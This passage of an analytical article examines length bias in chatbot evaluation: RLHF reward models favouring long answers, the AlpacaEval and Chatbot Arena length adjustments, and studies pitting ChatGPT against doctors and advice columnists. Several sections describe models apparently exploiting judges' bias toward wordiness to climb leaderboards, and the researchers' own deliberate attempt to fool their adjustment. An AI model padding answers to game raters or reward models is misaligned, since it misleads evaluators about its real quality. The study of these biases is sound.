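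This experiment's main weakness is that no people judged the answers. Singhal and colleagues warn that their simulated raters may themselves favour length, so similar win rates for the two kinds of training don't prove that readers would find the answers equally good.

They also tested ways to stop answers from getting longer. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards during training cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with those from normal RLHF. But the same change lowered the win rate to 46% on Stack and 41% on RLCD, and a direct penalty on length made training fail on two of the three datasets.

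Balancing the preference data so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one had equally mixed results. On Stack, it produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203, and they beat the normal RLHF answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data could barely predict preferences, with an accuracy of 52.6%. On RLCD, the balanced reward model's rewards still had a correlation of 0.62 with length.

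### Do models still write more than they need to?

Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, compared 12 language models with reference answers to mostly factual questions. They were interested in the energy that long answers waste. This table gives average lengths in tokens for the two OpenAI models:

| Questions | Reference answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
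|---|---|---|---|
| DOLLY (general instructions) | 68.3 | 78.2 | 123.3 |
| GooAQ (Google searches) | 27.4 | 63.1 | 142.3 |
| MS MARCO (Bing searches) | 22.8 | 40.3 | 127.8 |
| NarrativeQA (plots of novels) | 7.1 | 23.4 | 44.7 |
| TweetQA (tweets) | 4.0 | 12.7 | 22.8 |

GPT-4o mini, the newer model, wrote between 1.6 and 3.2 times as much as GPT-3.5. Some other models wrote far more. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged 1,671.7 tokens on TweetQA, where the reference answers averaged four. The researchers cut every answer off at about 2,000 tokens, so this average seems to reflect a failure to stop generating text more than a tendency to give detail.

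Two of the researchers also labeled the parts of 500 answers by purpose. On average, the core answer made up only about 42% of the text. Much of the rest was also useful, with additional helpful information taking up 21% of the text and explanations 11.5%. Pleasantries, such as offers of further help, took up 5.2%. About 18% was irrelevant, mostly because of the Llama 3 and Phi-3 models. In the OpenAI models' answers, the core answer made up most of the text.

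Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, produce even more text in total. The two that Poddar and colleagues tested averaged 586 and 669 tokens on DOLLY, of which 65% and 74% were reasoning. That leaves answers of about 206 and 175 tokens, between two and a half and three times as long as the reference answers. On GooAQ, the models' answers, excluding reasoning, were seven to ten times as long as the references.

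A newer comparison suggests that the problem persisted until at least the end of 2025. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* tested 76 models on 304 requests that need only a very short reply. Some asked for a single fact, such as the capital of Australia, and others for one line of code. A third group contained almost no information, such as the single word "help", and ideally received a brief question or acknowledgment. The paper scored each reply by the number of characters beyond the shortest sufficient one. Typical excess varied about tenfold across models. GPT-3.5 had the least, and GPT-5.2 had considerably more.

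Newer models therefore aren't reliably briefer, and OpenAI's seem to have become wordier since the version in the Reddit medical study. But the questions in these tests were chosen because they need little explanation, whereas a frightened patient may want more than one fact. The tests also don't include the models released this year.

### Training and prompting for shorter answers

Developers of public reward models have started to correct for length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect answer of about 184 words and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one just as often when the correct answer is padded.

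The oldest model picked the correct answer about as often as chance when the answers had ordinary lengths, but much more often when the correct one was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for wordy answers, and these models sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one. Fein and colleagues reduced both biases by finding a pattern in the reward model's internal activity that separates wordy answers from concise ones, and removing it before the model calculates the reward. This did not make the models less accurate.

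All five reward models also gave lower scores to hedged answers. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average, and they scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Training on such rewards would discourage hedging, which is another reason to doubt that chatbots' answers are long because of constant hedging.

Fein and colleagues also warn that correcting for one feature, such as length, can push a model towards exploiting another, because these features tend to go together with quality and with each other. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) addresses this problem and cites work from July 2026 on length bias in reward models and on penalties for long reasoning, so researchers evidently don't regard the problem as solved. It is harder to tell how far the big commercial developers correct for length, because they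 don't publish their reward models.

Answers can also get longer for reasons other than a human preference for length. *Elongation*, an entry in an online glossary, points out that models trained on problems with checkable solutions learn to reason at greater length because more steps give them more chances to get the answer right. But this mainly lengthens the reasoning, which readers may never see.

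Prompting is the simplest way to shorten answers. When Poddar and colleagues told models to give only the minimal answer, responses became up to 88% shorter and overlapped more with the reference answers. The greater overlap means that the shorter responses usually kept the core answer, though some improvement is expected because a short answer naturally overlaps more with a short reference. Fine-tuning was less successful. Training Phi-3-mini on human-written answers made its answers about a quarter longer relative to the references, possibly because it became worse at stopping.

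### Why a taste for length counts twice

RLHF gives the chatbots in these studies an advantage over the experts, because developers train them on raters' preferences and researchers then use other raters' preferences to judge their answers. If both groups of raters prefer long answers, the chatbots learn to write longer answers and get higher ratings for them.

In the invented example from the start, raters chose the longer answer 65% of the time and the AI wrote more in 90% of pairs, which gave it a 62% win rate. If the AI wrote more in only half of the pairs, the same raters would give it

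0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.50

or no advantage at all. A taste for length among a study's raters only helps the AI if something has already made its answers longer, and RLHF is one of the things that can do this.

The summary study is the most extreme case because the same pool of contractors supplied the training data and judged the results. The model had learned its judges' preferences, while the Reddit posters had written their summaries for other readers. In the medical and therapy studies, the judges were clinicians, patients or members of the public, whose tastes may differ from those of OpenAI's raters. In Hannover, the raters' definition of quality treated padding as a flaw, and ChatGPT's longer answers gained almost no advantage.

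The raters' approval still has value, because RLHF can also teach a model to be clearer or more useful, and raters are right to reward that. In the summary study, raters still preferred the model's summaries about 65% of the time after the adjustment for length. Some of that remaining advantage could come from the model having learned the raters' other tastes, which adjusting for length doesn't remove. A confident tone could help a chatbot in the same way, since reward models give hedged answers lower scores even when they are correct.

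## Chatbot leaderboards that adjust for length

If preference training makes chatbots write more and raters favor longer answers, a ranking based on preferences partly measures how much each chatbot writes. In 2024, two well-known leaderboards began using regressions to adjust for length. They only compare AI models with one another, but they have far more data than any study that compares AI with experts, and those studies could use the same regressions.

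### AlpacaEval, where a language model is the judge

AlpacaEval is an automatic test of how well a chatbot follows instructions. The chatbot and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 fixed instructions. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. It reads the two answers to each instruction in random order and gives a probability that the chatbot's answer is better. The chatbot's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

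The creators of AlpacaEval originally left length alone, because human raters in their data had similar biases. Once it became a public leaderboard, though, developers could climb it by making their models wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what each win rate would be if the chatbot's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression with three terms:

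P(chatbot preferred) = logistic(model + length + question)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. Positive totals give more than 50% and negative ones less.

The model term is the chatbot's strength relative to the baseline, apart from length. The question term allows for the baseline finding some instructions harder than others, and for some chatbots being more affected by this than others. It mainly makes the other estimates more precise. The length term is

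φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

where φ measures how much length matters in that chatbot's comparisons. The tanh function makes the effect level off. A gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as 0.995, so going from two to three makes hardly any difference.

To adjust for length, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate from the other two. Claude 3 Opus, for example, had a win rate of 29.0%, with answers about two thirds as long as the baseline's. If all questions were alike, a model term of −0.39 and a length term of −0.51 would roughly fit its results:

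before: logistic(−0.39 − 0.51) = 29%

after: logistic(−0.39) = 40%

Its published win rate after adjustment is 40.4%.

### How much the adjustment changed

To test the adjustment, the researchers told several models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. These are the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers, before and after the adjustment:

| Model | Concise answers | Ordinary answers | Detailed answers |
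|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 15.8% | 9.2% → 19.3% | 12.8% → 22.0% |

A sentence in the prompt asking for concise or detailed answers could change GPT-4 Turbo's score by 41 points before the length adjustment, but by only about 10 after it. Most of the remaining gap is between the concise and ordinary answers, possibly because the concise answers left out useful content and the detailed ones added little except length.

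The adjustment worked less well for some weaker models. The gap between GPT-3.5's concise and detailed answers grew from 5.4 points to 6.2, though it shrank relative to the model's win rate. By this relative measure, which Dubois and colleagues use, the average variation across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%.

The leaderboard also changed considerably:

| Model | Length relative to baseline | Unadjusted win rate | Adjusted win rate | Change in rank |
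|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% | Up 5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% | Up 20 |
| Claude 2 | 52% | 17.2% | 28.2% | Up 9 |
| Snorkel's version of Mistral | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% | Down 8 |
| Contextual's version of Mistral | 123% | 33.2% | 29.7% | Down 8 |

Before the adjustment, both versions of Mistral, an open model, ranked above Claude 3 Opus. The biggest drops were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the researchers' suspicion that some had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

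Dubois and colleagues then compared AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Across 38 models, adjusting for length raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The p-value for the increase was 0.07, so it could still be due to chance.

Chatbot Arena did not yet adjust for length. If its voters had favored long answers as much as GPT-4 did, removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval should have made the two rankings agree less. The rankings agreed more, which suggests that GPT-4 favored long answers more than people did, and that its preferences are a poor guide to how much length affects human raters' choices.

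### How to fool the adjustment

Dubois and colleagues also tried to cheat their own method. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The unadjusted win rate was 3.7%, as expected when most answers are useless, but a simple version of the adjustment raised it to 25.9%. Short answers always lost in this data and answers of normal length usually won, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that GPT-4 would win often if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

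The researchers added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a large value. The penalty cut the score to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the unadjusted score.

Experts could benefit from the same flaw without trying to cheat. If a doctor writes one careless line when she is busy and a good 200-word answer when she knows the subject well, a regression would overestimate how well she would do if she always wrote 200 words.

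A simpler method did even worse on this test. It splits the questions into those where the chatbot wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote less, then averages the two win rates, so it has the usual problems of subsetting. The truncated answers gained 40.8 points, presumably because the few good long ones counted for half the score.

### Chatbot Arena, where users vote

On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, anyone can type a question and get answers from two anonymous models. The user votes for the better answer and only then sees which models wrote them. By June 2026, the text leaderboard had more than 6.8 million votes on 366 models (Arena, 2026).

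The site can't simply rank models by their win rates, because some face harder opponents than others. Its creators instead used the Bradley-Terry model from 1952, as they explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). Each AI model gets a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one will beat the other:

P(A beats B) = logistic(score of A − score of B)

This is the formula for reward models from the previous section, with scores in place of rewards. A computer searches for the scores that best predict all the votes. Two models that were never paired in a vote can still be compared through their shared opponents.

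Only differences between scores matter, so the site has to choose a fixed score for one model. In its analysis of votes from mid-2025, LMArena (2025) set an older Mixtral model at 1,114. The site also scales its published scores to resemble chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead over another has an expected win rate of about 64% against it.

In August 2024, the team behind the site, LMSYS, introduced "style control". As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, this adds the difference in length and three differences in formatting to the regression:

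P(A beats B) = logistic(score of A − score of B + γ × length difference + formatting terms)

The length difference is (A − B) / (A + B), where A and B are the lengths of the two answers in tokens. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The formatting terms are similar comparisons of the number of headers, lists and passages in bold. LMSYS puts all four differences on a common scale, so that the coefficients can be compared:

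| What the regression includes | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length matters by far the most in the regression. Leaving it out more than triples the coefficient for lists, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer, so the coefficient then includes some of the effect of length. The coefficient for length could likewise include the effect of anything that tends to come with longer answers and isn't in the regression, such as a better explanation.

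### What a coefficient of 0.249 means for a win rate

Suppose two models have equal scores and format their answers alike. With answers of the same length, each should win half the time. LMSYS doesn't spell out the common scale, but the usual choice makes one unit equal to one standard deviation. If model A's answer is longer by one unit, its win rate becomes

logistic(0 + 0.249) = 56.2%

so the extra length is worth 6.2 percentage points. With two units, A would win 62.2% of the time. On the leaderboard, one unit of length is worth about 43 points.

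The same coefficient adds fewer percentage points when one side is already far ahead. If A would win 80% of votes at equal length, one extra unit raises this to 83.7%, a gain of 3.7 points. The points that length adds in one study therefore can't simply be subtracted from the AI's win rate in another.

### Which models rose and fell

These are some of the overall ranks from August 2024. Several models can share a rank when the votes can't separate them.

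| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2 mini and GPT-4o mini, which are smaller and cheaper versions of other models, had been level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell well behind it after both adjustments. LMSYS also says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed at sixth. On hard prompts, it rose from fourth to third.

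Length has the largest coefficient, but adjusting for it moved Claude 3 Opus up only two places, while adjusting for formatting moved it up eight. How far a model moves depends on both the size of the coefficient and how much the model's style differs from that of other models. Adjusting for formatting alone also removes some of the effect of length, because longer answers tend to have more formatting.

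Longer answers still won more often on a newer leaderboard. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes that users cast during ordinary conversations with a chatbot. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (The figures don't add up to 100% because users could also declare a tie.) Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

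Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, although something else about the slower answers could explain the preference. If Scale AI is right, people give chatbots credit for apparent effort, as raters may have done in the therapy studies.

### Style control in 2026

Arena still uses style control on some of its leaderboards. According to the description of its public dataset of past leaderboards, Arena publishes the text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without the adjustment. The other six, which cover web development, images and video, have no adjusted version.

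The adjusted ranking seems to be the standard one for text. An August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) announced that the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. Arena would have had little reason to announce this if the ordinary model were already the default elsewhere.

Arena has also added terms to the regression for two other biases. Since May 2026, it has counted votes from some conversations that began with a single chatbot. In these, users favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier replies.

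Those two additions are easy to defend, because being shown on the left, for example, doesn't make an answer better. The case for adjusting for other features is less clear. In 2025, Arena extended style control to emojis and tone, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Adjusting for a cheerful tone may be reasonable when someone wants help with a spreadsheet, but in a comparison of replies to people in distress, it could remove much of the warmth that researchers want to measure.

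### Does adjustment punish useful detail?

The main objection to these adjustments is that longer answers are often better. LMSYS gives the example of a question that requires reasoning, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. If the regression attributes that improvement to length, the adjustment removes credit the model deserves.

Both regressions reduce this problem by including a term for each model's overall strength. Without that term, they would overstate the effect of length, because better models write more. ascl1u's unreviewed analysis of Arena votes suggests that this bias can be large. The coefficient for word count was 0.58 at first, but only 0.14 in votes between evenly matched models.

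But strength terms account only for differences between models. With them included, the length coefficient depends largely on what happens when the same model writes more than usual relative to its opponents. The model may write more because it can give more useful detail on that question, and voters may prefer the answer for the same reason. In that case the coefficient is too high, and a model that always writes long answers loses credit for some of the detail that won it votes. If a model instead rambles on questions it can't answer well, its longest answers will be among its worst, and the coefficient will be too low.

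LMSYS calls style control a first step and warns that length and quality may be correlated in ways the regression can't detect. It planned to address this with randomized trials of length and formatting. In the meantime, it publishes both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings so that readers can compare them. It also admits that the choice of what to adjust for is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

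Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want a comparison at equal length. Unlike LMSYS, they correctly treat length as a mediator and not a confounder. Their best evidence that the adjustment doesn't remove too much is that it brought AlpacaEval closer to the human votes. This is a reasonable defense of the method as a whole, but the 38 models ranged from very weak to very strong, so the correlation across all of them could be high even if the adjustment is unfair to a few models that give detailed answers.

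Publishing both rankings seems best for now. The unadjusted one is more relevant to someone choosing a chatbot, and the adjusted one is more useful for telling whether a new model has improved or just writes more.

### What this means for comparisons with experts

The regressions would need few changes for a study comparing AI with experts. Researchers could replace the model term with one for whether an AI or an expert wrote the answer, keep the terms for length and question difficulty, and set the length difference to zero. OpenAI's adjustment in the summary study was a simpler version of this.

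Arena's length coefficient gives a rough estimate of how much length helped ChatGPT in the Reddit study. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52, a difference of 0.60 on Arena's measure. LMSYS doesn't report the measure's standard deviation. If it was 0.3, the gap would be about two standard deviations, and length alone would give ChatGPT a win rate of about 62%. If it was 0.2, the win rate would be about 68%. ChatGPT's actual win rate was 78.6%, so on these assumptions length would account for about 40% to 60% of its advantage over the 50% expected by chance.

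That range shouldn't be taken very seriously. Arena's coefficient is an average over everything its users ask about, including code and fiction, and Arena found that style has a different effect in search. Its users also vote on answers to their own questions, whereas the clinicians in the Reddit study judged answers to strangers' questions. Arena's users may be better judges of whether an answer meets their needs, but many couldn't tell whether medical advice is correct.

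No human authors appear on these leaderboards either, so the coefficient reflects what happens when chatbots write more. Length may be a better sign of quality in doctors' answers than in chatbots', because a busy doctor usually writes an extra paragraph only if she has a reason to.

Researchers could estimate a length coefficient from their own votes instead of borrowing one, but this requires answers that overlap in length. Lack of overlap is much less of a problem on chatbot leaderboards. The top 15 models in Dubois and colleagues' table had average answer lengths between 52% and 128% of the baseline's.

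The patient messages in Kim and colleagues' study show how the AlpacaEval formula would fail when the two sides' answer lengths don't overlap. The AI's replies were about 1,216 characters longer on average. If the two sides' lengths varied independently, the standard deviation of the difference was about 440 characters. For roughly two thirds of pairs, the gap would then be between 1.8 and 3.8 standard deviations, which the tanh function would turn into a number between 0.94 and 1.00. Because this number would vary so little, the regression could hardly separate the effect of length from the effect of AI authorship. The penalty on φ would then make the regression attribute most of the combined effect to authorship, so the AI would seem to keep nearly all of its lead at equal length, even if length were the main reason for it.

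## Advice columnists and ChatGPT at equal length

A regression can only estimate what raters would choose if both answers were equally long. Howe and colleagues ran the most direct test of length in any of these comparisons between AI and human experts, by asking GPT-4 for shorter answers and repeating their survey. ChatGPT kept most of its lead. About 73% of the new participants thought its answer was better than the advice columnist's, compared with at least 77% when its answers were twice as long.

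### Two surveys at two lengths

In the first survey, GPT-4's answers averaged 280.9 words and the columnists' averaged 142.2. About eight of the 404 participants judged each of the 50 pairs of answers. The second survey had 401 new participants. Telling GPT-4 to stay under each columnist's word count brought its average down to 143.2 words. That is still slightly above the columnists' average, so GPT-4 must have exceeded the limit for some letters.

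The length check was a good idea, but the researchers added it late. Howe's *ChatGPT* (2023), the plan he registered before the first survey, doesn't mention length. The researchers registered a separate plan for the second survey.

The paper shows the participants' choices in a chart without printing the percentages, but most of them can be worked out from its t values. A t value is the distance between a share and 50%, divided by the share's standard error (the typical size of its chance fluctuations). In the second survey, "better" had a t value of 10.2, which 400 independent votes would produce if 72.7% of them went to ChatGPT:

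(0.727 − 0.5) / √(0.727 × 0.273 / 399) = 10.2

As a check, the same calculation gives 84.5% for a question on which the paper does report the share, as 85%. These are the results for all five questions:

| Participants who chose ChatGPT's answer as | Survey 1 (281 words against 142) | Survey 2 (143 words against 142) |
|---|---|---|
| More balanced | At least 79% | 75% |
| More complete | At least 81% | 77% |
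| More empathetic | At least 76% | 69% |
| More helpful | At least 78% | 74% |
| Better | At least 77% | 73% |

The first survey's figures are only minimums because the researchers calculated its t values differently from the second survey's. The first analysis took into account that people who read the same letter tend to agree, which makes the standard error larger and the t value smaller. The researchers planned to do the same in the second survey, but they got a software warning about a problem with the model, so they treated all the votes as independent.

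The two surveys' methods give different t values for the same percentage, so the fall in the t value for "better" from 12.6 to 10.2 does not measure how much ChatGPT's lead shrank. In the first survey, 77% of participants said they would rather have a human answer their own question, and the t value was 11.3. The second survey's method would have given a t value of about 12.8 for the same 77%.

### How much of the lead came from length

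ChatGPT's advantage above chance on which answer was better was at least 27 points in the first survey and 23 points at equal length. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gives better advice* puts the first survey's shares at about 70% to 85%. If the share for "better" was 85%, the original advantage was 35 points. Length therefore accounted for between a seventh and a third of that advantage.

The true figure is probably nearer a seventh. On the question about wanting a human answer, the calculated minimum is 75%, two points below the actual 77%. If the minimum for "better" is also about two points too low, ChatGPT's original win rate was about 79%, and length accounted for roughly a fifth of its advantage. In OpenAI's summary study, the share estimated by regression was a quarter.

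Arena's length coefficient predicts nearly the same drop. On Arena's measure, answers of 281 and 142 words differ by 0.33. Adding the effect of that gap to a win rate of 72.7% gives 78% to 80%, with the same two guesses for the standard deviation as in the Reddit calculation. The match may be a coincidence, but it offers some reassurance that the two methods can agree when one side's answers are only twice as long as the other's.

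Shortening the answers seems to have reduced ChatGPT's share of the votes most on empathy, by at least seven points. Its share fell by at least four points on completeness, which one would expect to depend most on length, and it still won 77% of those votes. However, the actual drops may exceed these minimums by different amounts, so the drop on empathy may not be the largest.

The size of the drop is uncertain too. With about 400 people in each survey, the difference between two win rates has a margin of error of around six points. Howe and colleagues also ran the surveys one after the other instead of assigning people to them at random. The share of participants who wanted a human to answer their own question rose from 77% in the first survey to 85% in the second, which is more than chance would usually produce. If the two groups differed in this, they may also have had different tastes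 in advice. A single survey that showed both versions of ChatGPT's answers to randomly chosen participants would have avoided this problem.

Another limitation is that only ChatGPT's length changed. Nobody asked the columnists for 281 words or made their answers longer than ChatGPT's, as Yang and colleagues did with the weaker pieces of legal work. This made the test harder for ChatGPT in one way, because GPT-4 had to write at half its usual length while the columnists wrote at their usual length. But the columnists might have gained more from extra space than ChatGPT did.

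The test also covers only a moderate cut, from 281 words to 143. ChatGPT wrote four times as much as the doctors on Reddit, and cutting its answers from 211 words to the doctors' 52 would probably remove more of their useful content.

### Advice written to entertain

Advice columnists write for thousands of readers besides the letter writer, many of whom want to be amused. An article in The Conversation about the study gives an example. A young marine biologist in Southern California had fallen in love with a man who had to move to the Rocky Mountains, but she thought a long-distance relationship would be irrational. In about 75 words, the columnist mocked her for being "so hip, so slick", told her to try it for six months, and added that the dolphins she studied would agree. GPT-4 called her situation "incredibly challenging" and suggested that there might be "a coastal town near mountains".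 It ended by saying that whatever she chose should feel right for both of them.

The printed part of GPT-4's answer is about 90 words long, so length isn't the main difference between it and the columnist's answer. Participants would understandably find GPT-4 more balanced and more empathetic. But the columnist gave the biologist a clear recommendation with a time limit, while GPT-4 mostly restated her problem and hedged its suggestions. GPT-4's one concrete idea doesn't work, because the Rockies are far from the coast.

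If many of the 50 columns were like this one, ChatGPT's 73% partly reflects a preference for kind answers over funny ones. Howe and colleagues wanted a task in which the human experts were trying to be empathetic, and this columnist plainly wasn't. The ten advice columns they came from ranged from workplace advice in *Ask a Manager* to etiquette in *Miss Manners*, but the paper doesn't report results for each, so it's unclear whether ChatGPT owed its lead to a few sharp-tongued columnists.

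The study also used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge answers to a stranger's letter. They weren't the people a columnist writes for, and someone who reads a column every week probably likes the columnist's voice.

Average ratings may also undervalue advice that divides people. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) point out that two pieces of advice, one rated 1 out of 7 and the other rated 7, might help someone more than one safe piece rated 5, because the person can ignore the bad one. They also suspect that training on human feedback makes chatbots avoid controversial statements.

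### Columnists with more space

Terwiesch and Meincke ran their own comparison at nearly equal length, using a columnist whose replies are longer and less humorous. He is the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The researchers took 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's training and gave the model one of Appiah's other replies to imitate. They revised the prompt until its answers resembled his in length and paragraph format. Appiah's replies averaged 343 words and GPT-4's averaged 323.

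Some raters saw one answer at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers, without being told who wrote them, and chose the more useful one:

| Raters | Average usefulness (Appiah / GPT-4) | GPT-4 preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 / 5.06 | 60% of 517 choices |
| MBA students | 4.27 / 4.21 | 51% of 263 choices |
| Academics and clergy | 4.94 / 4.92 | 55% of 110 choices |

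Only the 60% among online participants differs significantly from chance. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports a later experiment with the same dilemmas. Another 212 online participants compared the unlabelled answers and chose GPT-4's about 54% of the time.

Among online participants, GPT-4 led Appiah by 4 to 10 points, much less than ChatGPT's 23-point lead over the ten columnists at equal length. This is probably partly because GPT-4 was imitating Appiah's style, so raters had less chance to prefer it for a gentler tone. Appiah may also be harder to beat than the average columnist, and his replies were more than twice as long as the ten columnists'. The two studies can't separate these explanations, but the smaller lead suggests that matching length doesn't make a comparison fair if the styles still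 differ.

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, the Swedish newspaper's experts wrote far more than Appiah, with a median of 834 words, but still didn't outscore GPT-4. The clinicians rated GPT-4's answers higher for emotional empathy (3.45 out of 5 against 3.05), and the difference in scientific quality was not statistically significant (3.46 against 3.21). GPT-4 had access to 20 earlier columns and instructions to copy their style. The test was small, since the survey used only six letters and one author had written most of the expert answers, but it suggests that AI can match experts even when they write long answers.

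### Is choosing a length part of the task?

Howe and colleagues set no word limit in their first survey because they considered choosing an appropriate length "integral to the task". A good adviser has to judge how much to write, because a long answer can bore the reader and a short one can seem cold. On this view, a study that fixes the length removes part of the skill it is meant to test.

This is a good defence of the first survey, which shows how people react to the answers ChatGPT normally gives. But it is a weaker reason to credit ChatGPT with good judgement, because the columnists had to fit a newspaper column and so didn't choose their length purely by what the letter writer needed. GPT-4 also seems to have adapted its length to the letter less than the columnists did. Its answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' averaged 142, and the paper's test statistics imply standard deviations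 of roughly 63 words for GPT-4 and about 87 for the columnists. Some of the columnists' variation must come from some columns being longer than others. Still, GPT-4 wrote between 200 and 350 words for most letters, which looks more like a default length than a judgement about how much each letter needed.

The argument makes little difference to the advice column result, because ChatGPT won at both lengths. It matters much more for the medical studies in which AI wrote four or more times as much as the doctors. Readers can take ChatGPT's 78.6% win rate on Reddit as reported if they accept the argument, but they have no reliable figure to replace it if they don't.

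### Preferring the AI's answer but wanting a human's

After choosing between the answers, participants imagined having a social dilemma of their own and needing written advice. In the first survey, 77% wanted a human to answer, and in the second, 85% did. Since the advice would be written either way, this preference wasn't just a wish for conversation.

The participants knew by then that a computer had written one of the two answers, but not which one. Howe and colleagues suggest that participants might have been more willing to ask a computer if they had known it wrote the answer they liked.

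Meincke and colleagues tested something close to this with 642 online participants and the Ethicist dilemmas. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% preferred a human expert to an AI. Among people who read both answers with correct labels, 53.2% chose Appiah's, compared with 46.3% of those who read them without labels. Much of the reluctance to take advice from an AI seems to disappear once people read the AI's answer. However, the first group chose whom they would rather receive advice from, while the others chose the more useful of two texts. A person can find a chatbot's answer more useful and still want to hear from a human, so the wording of the question may explain part of the difference.

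### Advice about self-discipline on Reddit

Howe and colleagues used a model from June 2023, and newer models tend to write more. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, on 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with motivation and habits. For each post, they took the comment with the most net upvotes and another highly ranked one, and had each model write a reply. Their prompt asked for a succinct reply in the style of a typical Reddit commenter, without bullet points.

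The 161 raters worked as teachers, recruiters, counsellors, fitness trainers or in similar jobs. The researchers call them experts but concede that they may not technically be. Each rater read two posts and ranked the four unlabelled replies to each, first by overall quality and then by how much they would help the person over the next few months. Both models ranked clearly above both Reddit comments, and the gap was wider for long-term benefit. The newer model, GPT-5, did no better than GPT-4o, and raters scored it slightly lower on most qualities.

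The researchers counted the words in the responses to 25 of the posts. The top comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's replies averaged 191, or 1.7 times as many, a slightly smaller gap than in the first advice-column survey. The Reddit comments again varied much more in length, with a standard deviation of 106 words against GPT-4o's 52, so many of them must have been as long as GPT-4o's replies. A length adjustment requires this overlap, but Kumar and colleagues didn't make one, so it isn't clear how much of GPT-4o's lead came from its extra 78 words.

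In a second study, the researchers used GPT-5 to edit the top comments and GPT-4o's replies. In one version of each, GPT-5 looked for gaps in the advice and filled them. In the other, it could only make changes that the first study's raters had suggested. Another 49 raters ranked the four edited versions:

| Edited version | Average length | Best overall | Most long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
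| Top comment, gaps filled by GPT-5 | 317 words | 1st | 3rd |
| GPT-4o's reply, gaps filled by GPT-5 | Not reported | 2nd | 1st |
| GPT-4o's reply, raters' suggestions | Not reported | 3rd | 2nd |
| Top comment, raters' suggestions | 120 words | 4th | 4th |

The 317-word version of the top comment beat the 120-word version on both questions, which fits a preference for length. But GPT-5 had also been free to add anything missing from the original. One 22-word top comment told a lonely, unemployed 31-year-old to become a fitness instructor. GPT-5 expanded it to about 155 words, adding a first step that takes five minutes, cheap ways into the job, a plan for bad days and a crisis number. Most of this is useful, though GPT-5 had been instructed to match the original's length.

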